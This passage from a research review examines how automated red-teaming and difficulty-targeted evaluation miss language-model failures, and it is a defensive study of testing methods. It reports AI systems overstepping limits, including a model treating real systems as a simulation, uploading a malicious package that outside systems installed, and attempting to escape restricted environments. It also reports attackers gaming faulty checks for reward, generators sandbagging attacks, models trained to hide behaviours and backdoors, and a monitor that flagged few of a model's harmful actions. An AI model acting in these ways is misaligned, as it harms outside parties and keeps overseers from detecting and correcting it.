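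GPT-Red outperformed GPT-5.5 on harder scenarios. Both models tried to make a coding agent leak data in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. The comparison was small, with ten scenarios and three runs per attacker.

"Hard" here means hard for the attacker. In these scenarios the target resists everything a weaker attacker tries, so a tester using GPT-5.5 would have classed them as easy for the target. The pass probability depends on the attack as well as the scenario, and a stronger attacker can write an attack that the target fails even when it passes all of a weaker attacker's attempts. A region that looks safe may therefore reflect only the limits of the attack generator.

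The attackers also learned to exploit faulty checks. In tests of whether a model follows its developer's rules, they often found ambiguous cases in which a harmless request made the checking program record a violation. They were rewarded for these cases even though the fault lay in the rule or the check.

GPT-Red did better than human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and made it cut a price, order an expensive item for resale at 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

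Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The competition test could not measure that ability, since GPT-Red was given the scenarios and goals and only had to write the attacks. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and attempts to get past refusals.

### How far the resistance carries over

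The team kept the stronger half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, along with one data set from each type of task and all of agentic coding. In tests on this held-out data, GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the best result and slightly more than half in the weakest, so its resistance clearly extended beyond the attacks it had trained on. Scoring errors probably explain only some of the attacks that counted as successful in the weakest result.

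In a fresh round of attacks, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts, a much lower rate than before. The attacks took place in a copy of the competition's scenarios, and GPT-Red could try drafts first. The test left out further defences in OpenAI's products, which should make real attacks harder still.

The two results are difficult to compare because the stored attacks had already succeeded against other models, whereas GPT-Red devised the fresh ones against a model trained on GPT-Red's own output. Part of the low success rate may therefore reflect familiarity with GPT-Red. An equally strong attacker that took no part in the training would give a better estimate of the model's robustness. After the team corrected one grading error, the results also showed that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack people had written for the competition, but those people were not trying to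 beat GPT-5.6.

The boundary between attacks that a model resists and attacks that beat it can move quickly within one series of models. Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning nearly always beat GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the direct prompt injections of this kind.

### Goals the attacker has not practised

An attacker's success can drop sharply on new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on one list of goals and tested it on another, mostly behaviours that are rare in content-safety data.

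| | Familiar goals | Unfamiliar goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| After training | 85% | 29.4% |

The fall from 85% to 29% exaggerates the loss, because the two columns use different judges. A language model with a written rubric judged the familiar goals, and programs that look for specific signs of failure judged the unfamiliar ones. Within each column, where the judge stays the same, training multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on familiar goals but by only 1.4 on unfamiliar ones.

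More training widened the gap between success on familiar and unfamiliar goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier. Choosing an attacker by its results on familiar goals was also misleading. The table shows the attacker that did best in validation, but another, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on unfamiliar goals.

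Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no such loss when they trained on AdvBench goals and tested on HarmBench, but both benchmarks contain mainly requests for harmful content. Success on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of goals, such as making a model recommend software packages that do not exist.

On some unfamiliar goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training. The NVIDIA researchers traced this to the step that writes the attacker's instructions. That step had changed the goals so much that the attacker pursued one behaviour while the detector looked for another. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the zeros for perfect safety.

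### Covering every category first

A tester can also widen a search by giving it a list of risks to cover. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe a Microsoft system that does this without training any of its models. It first runs one test in each of twelve risk categories. After that, it usually chooses categories by Thompson sampling, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does with requests, but draws a failure rate for each category from this distribution:

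failure rate ~ Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

A category with three failures and one pass has an average draw of 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a category with one pass and no failures. This rule puts the most testing into categories where the target always fails, unlike a search for items that the target fails about half the time.

In one run of 99 tests, the opening round found no failures. The first appeared in test 13, and 58 of the 87 tests after the opening round (67%) went to the two weakest categories. If the other 29 were spread evenly, each of the remaining ten categories received about four tests, including the opening round. Even if the target passed all four, its true failure rate in that category could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Broad coverage at the start can reveal common weaknesses, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones.

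For every target that had a baseline, CART found more failures than replaying the original benchmark prompts did. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where replay found almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues stress that these rates describe what the search found, not how often failures occur in use. The search is designed to return to weak spots, and its results are not weighted to correct for that.

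They also measured how much the results depend on the models running the test. They used seven models as generator and as judge, in all 49 combinations, against the same target, Kimi K2.6. The failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. The choice of generator explained 73.9% of the variation, and the choice of judge 5.6%. The rest came from particular pairings and from chance, which they could not separate because they ran each pairing only once. Averaged over the judges, 58% of the tests generated by GPT-5.5 found failures, compared with 13% of those generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

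Longer runs did not remove this dependence. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, the failure rates had almost stopped changing after 285 tests, but they ranged from 28% to 77% depending on the judge. A stable failure rate can therefore reflect a search that has settled into a pattern rather than how safe the target is.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a program that searches combinations of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics from a public collection. Each trial draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts which is most likely to succeed. An attacker model turns the chosen combination into a message, and the result is used to update the network. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

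One setting controls how much the network explores. The table compares two versions with purely random combination, over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B:

| | Random | Mostly exploring | Mostly exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

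The exploiting version caused almost three times as many failures as the exploring one, but it used fewer distinct requests, and those were more alike. Ranking the two by attack success rate would favour the version that exposed the narrower set of problems. Both were better than random combination at finding distinct requests, so following up successes doesn't always reduce variety.

The exploiting version could also apply what it had learned to other targets. After training on the weaker Mistral-7B, it succeeded in 25% of trials against Llama-3-70B, compared with 9% for random combination and 45% for the version trained on Llama-3-70B itself. Training on an easier model can therefore help find failures in a harder one, but it missed many that direct training would have found.

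Zymet and colleagues also report a 93% success rate on HarmBench for Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts at each goal. If the attempts were independent and every goal equally hard, this would require a success rate of only 1.8% per attempt. Repetition can uncover failures this rare, but it cannot supply ideas missing from the collection. The attacker model can reword the collected requests and tactics, but nothing in the search steers it towards a tactic that nobody has recorded.

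### Generators that hold back

A generator may also refuse to write a test that it is able to write. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* by separating the job of explaining why each attack failed from the job of writing the next one. They used the same underlying model for both jobs and for the target, and varied only whether the work took place in the target's own session or in a separate one. The tests used simulated business software, and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place.

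| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

Explanations from the target's session were more useful because it still contained the instructions, tool results and reasoning that had led to the failed attack. But when the same session was used to write the next attempt, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and attack success fell by 17 percentage points. A developer who tested only this way would have judged the same model considerably safer.

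Counting refusals would not always reveal the problem. With GPT-5.1 in one agent framework, the target's session refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet success on direct misuse fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, in which the model writes a weaker attack than its own explanation calls for, but do not claim to know why it did so. In another framework, the same model refused 84% of tasks. With GPT-5.5, success fell by only 2.4 to 10.6 points, depending on the framework and type of attack.

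Training can remove some of a red-teaming model's reluctance to generate attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a reasoning model whose success rate started near zero, partly because it recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. They added a reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the attack, and the self-censorship faded after about ten training steps. Generators that work from a prompt alone, as in CART, don't get this training.

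Weak attacks can also mislead a search for the frontier. If the generator weakens a test that would have made the target fail, and the target passes the weaker version, the program records an easy item and may add difficulty elsewhere. If the generator does this mainly for the most dangerous requests, the target will look safest where a failure would do the most harm. Testers can look for this by giving the same goals to a second generator from a different developer and examining the goals on which only one generator succeeds.

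## Failures found by other means

Even two generators from different developers can miss the same failures. A stronger check on difficulty targeting is to examine failures that people found without it, in ordinary test sets, audits and transcripts of past runs. Some of these were rare failures on easy cases, some were near-certain failures on hard cases, and others had no stable place on a difficulty scale.

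### Questions written to fool a model

Around 2020, researchers who built question-answering systems began paying people to write questions that a particular model got wrong. This method targets questions beyond the model's frontier, but like a frontier search it discards whatever the model handles well. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that such a test can omit whole kinds of language because the old model already handles them. A new model could then rank first just by making different mistakes, since the test has no questions that would reveal them.

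Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, measured the effect in a randomised study. Online workers wrote questions about the same short Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled the language model BERT, and others wrote with no model involved. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside test sets when trained on the ordinary questions than on the adversarial ones.

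There were 148 "when" questions in a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 103 in a sample of the same size written to fool BERT, and 50 in a third containing only questions that did fool it. About half of the loss came from the writers, who had probably noticed that BERT was good with dates, and half from keeping only the successful questions. Saving the discarded attempts would recover only the questions lost in that last step. The lost questions were easy for BERT, so a frontier search would have dropped them too.

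Filtering against one model still has odd effects when that model is much larger than BERT. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them from the answer options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same questions that way. The filter had removed the clues Haiku could use but left many that worked for GPT-5.6.

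Using several models seems to help. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) built a safety benchmark from attacks on several development models and found no significant bias towards those models' families. A second version, with none of the original prompts, ranked ten models in almost the same order. The correlation was equivalent to only 4 of the 45 pairs changing places, but a stable ranking is weak evidence of coverage.

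### Easy for people, hard for the model

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that questions people find easy are generally easier for language models too. But there was no range of easy questions where users could rely on the larger and more heavily trained models to avoid errors, or on people to catch them.

Newer models still fail at some things that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. People solved 96.1% of them, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), all 30 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 362 everyday questions, 4.2% of the total. One question was about the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer.

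Judged by the models' own responses, these failures are on the hard side, even though they look as if they belong on the easy side. A frontier search would discard most of them as too hard, and calibration would delete the 362 trivia questions. A scale built from models' responses also can't mark a question as surprising, because it contains no information about how people would do.

A well-known example shows how narrowly a search can miss a failure. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

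| What the model received | Correct answers in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0% |
| The question and details about the user's car and location | 30% |
| The question and instructions to set out the situation and task first | 85% |

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes this kind of error to salience bias, in which the stated distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation would reject all three versions because their pass rates are too far from one half, and would look for a version in between. It might well find one, and a tester who read it would learn about the weakness, but the version people are most likely to type has a pass rate of zero.

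In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) found failures on problems that look easy by testing every problem in order of size until the first mistake. GPT-5.2 multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly, then got 127 × 82 wrong. It also gave the wrong answer when asked whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s. Newer models may not make these particular mistakes, but the method can catch rare errors that random sampling would probably miss. If only one of the 16,129 ordered pairs of numbers up to 127 caused an error, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 6% chance of including it.

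A frontier search would do even worse on these problems. Sato turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so each problem had a pass rate of either 0% or 100%, and none was near one half. The string 11000 is on the easy side by length but on the hard side by GPT-5.2's own answers.

Models that choose how long to reason may fail on easy problems for another reason. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested thirteen models on structural engineering problems. When Claude Fable 5.1 failed, it had typically stopped reasoning long before its limit and given a complete but wrong answer. One possible explanation is that it spent too little effort on problems it treated as routine. If so, success on harder problems would make the model look safer on easy ones than it is, because it puts more effort into the problems in a frontier test.

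### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers would need millions of clean runs to rule out a failure that occurs a few times in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from much smaller samples. They measure how often each test query causes a failure, even when the rate is far below 1%, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to estimate the failure rate of the worst query in a larger deployment.

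They first convert each query's failure rate, f, into a score:

score = −log(−log f)

For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line through the ten highest scores and extend it. A hypothetical test of 1,000 queries shows the effect, using just two points to fix the line:

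| Query's rank by risk | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.1% | measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1% | measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 13% | forecast |

In this example, no test query fails more than about 1% of the time, yet the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will fail at least 13% of the time. These are easy-side failures, and a frontier search would almost certainly drop even the two measured queries, discarding the results the forecast depends on.

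Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all their settings, this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

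Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a developer can compute directly from the model. Judging real replies takes far more runs. A smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku did this with at least 100 replies to each query. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that deployment brings more queries of the same kind, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when attackers adapt or users change. They note that searching directly for failures can find ones too rare to matter and miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest outputs, so the estimated risk falls to zero.

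Other researchers estimate how often a single fixed prompt causes a rare failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples replies from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights them to recover the original rate. The estimate can collapse if that distribution leaves out some of the ways the original model fails. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second distribution by repeatedly shifting sampling to partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Both methods could measure a failure that a frontier search would record as 40 passes out of 40, but someone has to choose the prompt first.

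### Models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can test audits by training a flaw into a model and checking whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

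With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it start the target's reply or have the target continue raw text made no difference when the agent wrote the inputs one at a time. When a helper model wrote a varied batch of inputs for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Most of that gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The gain was modest for models trained on examples of the behaviour, which are probably closer to a flaw that ordinary training might produce.

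The choice of scenarios mattered as well. The agent did slightly worse overall when it could also read transcripts that Petri, an automated auditing tool, produced from its standard scenarios. But it identified undue deference to users more often, rising from 17 of 64 runs to 41, while its success on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37.

These failures are unrelated to difficulty. A frontier search would find a few of them by chance, since flattery appears in many ordinary replies, but its judge would need criteria that already define them as failures. Opposing AI regulation, for example, is not a wrong answer to any particular test item. The auditing agent had the advantage of starting from the correct premise that every model had a hidden behavior.

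Some behaviours appear only in a certain context. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to write insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. An auditor saw 36 unlabelled outputs, drawn evenly from different conditions. Asking whether the model had a hidden behaviour was useless, because the auditor nearly always said yes, even about a normal model. When asked for the trigger instead, the auditor named the right one in 9 of 10 runs and never named it for the normal model. However, the researchers had made sure that the sample included the trigger condition, so this is evidence only that an auditor can recognise a trigger once it has been given outputs that show it, and finding those outputs was not tested.

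Giving the model the same tasks in different contexts was the effective step. A frontier search varies task difficulty and may leave the context unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) studies a model whose behaviour depends on the date, which benchmarks miss because they average over ordinary use. If every test item has the same date, the test cannot reveal this dependence at any difficulty.

### The same request in another style

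An ordinary change of style can have an effect similar to that of a planted hidden behaviour. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from an existing benchmark in five literary or scholarly styles, such as a theological debate, without changing what was being requested. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The rewrites were not tailored to any model, and each attack was a single message.

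This failure only partly fits a difficulty scale. Under the Rasch model, rewriting a request should shift every model's log-odds of failing by the same amount. The failure rate of Anthropic's models rose by 14 percentage points to 16.7%, a shift of about 2 logits. For Moonshot AI's models, it rose by 72.5 points, a shift of at least 3.7 logits whatever the starting rate. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over many requests. Still, it suggests that the styles made requests harder for every developer's models and also exposed a weakness that some have much more than others.

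Galisai and colleagues found the weakness because they thought of the styles. If a frontier search's generator had these styles in its list of tactics, the search would probably have kept many of the rewrites, since their average failure rate of 55% is close to the frontier. Without the styles, it would have recorded a 3.84% failure rate on the original requests and classed them as easy.

A search may underuse a tactic even when it is available. *AutoPI* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents that use tools. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique. The general attacker had spread its attempts too thinly or settled on weaker techniques, so its result made the model look safer than it was.

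### Real systems treated as a simulation

A developer found the most serious failures by rereading old test transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

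In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its environment as a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of the steps in its written reasoning. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model mention the possibility more often but did not significantly change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet.

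The exercise measured whether the model could find the secret, but the failure was in what the model was willing to do to outsiders along the way. Making the target easier or harder to break into would not have tested that directly. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. A generator that checks its tasks as SecProbe does would reject such an exercise because it accepts only tasks with a working solution.

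Once somebody has written the scenario, models do have failure rates on it. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and also tested whether models would try to escape a restricted environment during ordinary technical work:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
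| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are well within the range a frontier search can use, but they don't fit a single scale. Under the Rasch model, the safer of two models is safer on every item, but Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos 5.1 in the first scenario and far worse in the second. Anthropic warns against reading the rates too literally, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that caused severe harm had also correctly described the environment or the people in it as fake.

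The failure was therefore unrelated to difficulty, and a frontier search would probably have missed it. Run time would also have been an obstacle, since the original runs took 10 to 34 hours each and running one item 40 times would take at least 400 hours.

Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents involving six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500. Yet Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of the simulated runs. The failure looked rare largely because the conditions for it were rare, and no amount of testing under ordinary conditions would have shown how likely it was when those conditions occurred.

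The judge could also have missed this behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original transcript, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A search that relied on the monitor's reading of the original transcript would have recorded most of this behaviour as safe.

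### What adaptive search finds that fixed tests miss

Fixed tests also miss failures, and adaptive systems such as CART and GPT-Red find many of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's important failures may appear in its tool calls or in changes to files and records, even when its final answer looks fine. Neither CART nor GPT-Red aims for a pass rate of one half, so their results are stronger evidence for adapting to the target than for difficulty targeting.

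Software testing offers a cleaner comparison of methods given equal resources. *FaultLens* (2026) chose small sets of tests for automatically generated programs, then counted how many faults they exposed in programs not used to choose them. The active method picked tests that had exposed the most faults not yet covered. The mixed method alternated between this and exploration.

| Number of tests | Active | Mixed | Random |
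|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

Active selection is clearly best when only a few tests can be run, and its lead over random selection shrinks from 26.5 percentage points to 2.5 as the number of tests grows. It relies on new faults resembling old ones, which is a reasonable assumption for programs of the same kind. But active selection would not have helped with the cybersecurity incidents, for which Anthropic had no similar test.

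No published study appears to give frontier-targeted and broad sampling the same budget on the same language model and compare the failures they find. Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared adaptive with random selection, but measured how well each reproduced a ranking or a score. Zymet and colleagues counted failures, but their program searched for the attacks most likely to succeed. A direct comparison would need to use the same pool of requests, the same judge and the same number of runs for both methods. It would have to count distinct failures and estimate how often each would occur in use. It would also need planted failures of known frequency, because otherwise nobody could tell how many failures both methods had missed.
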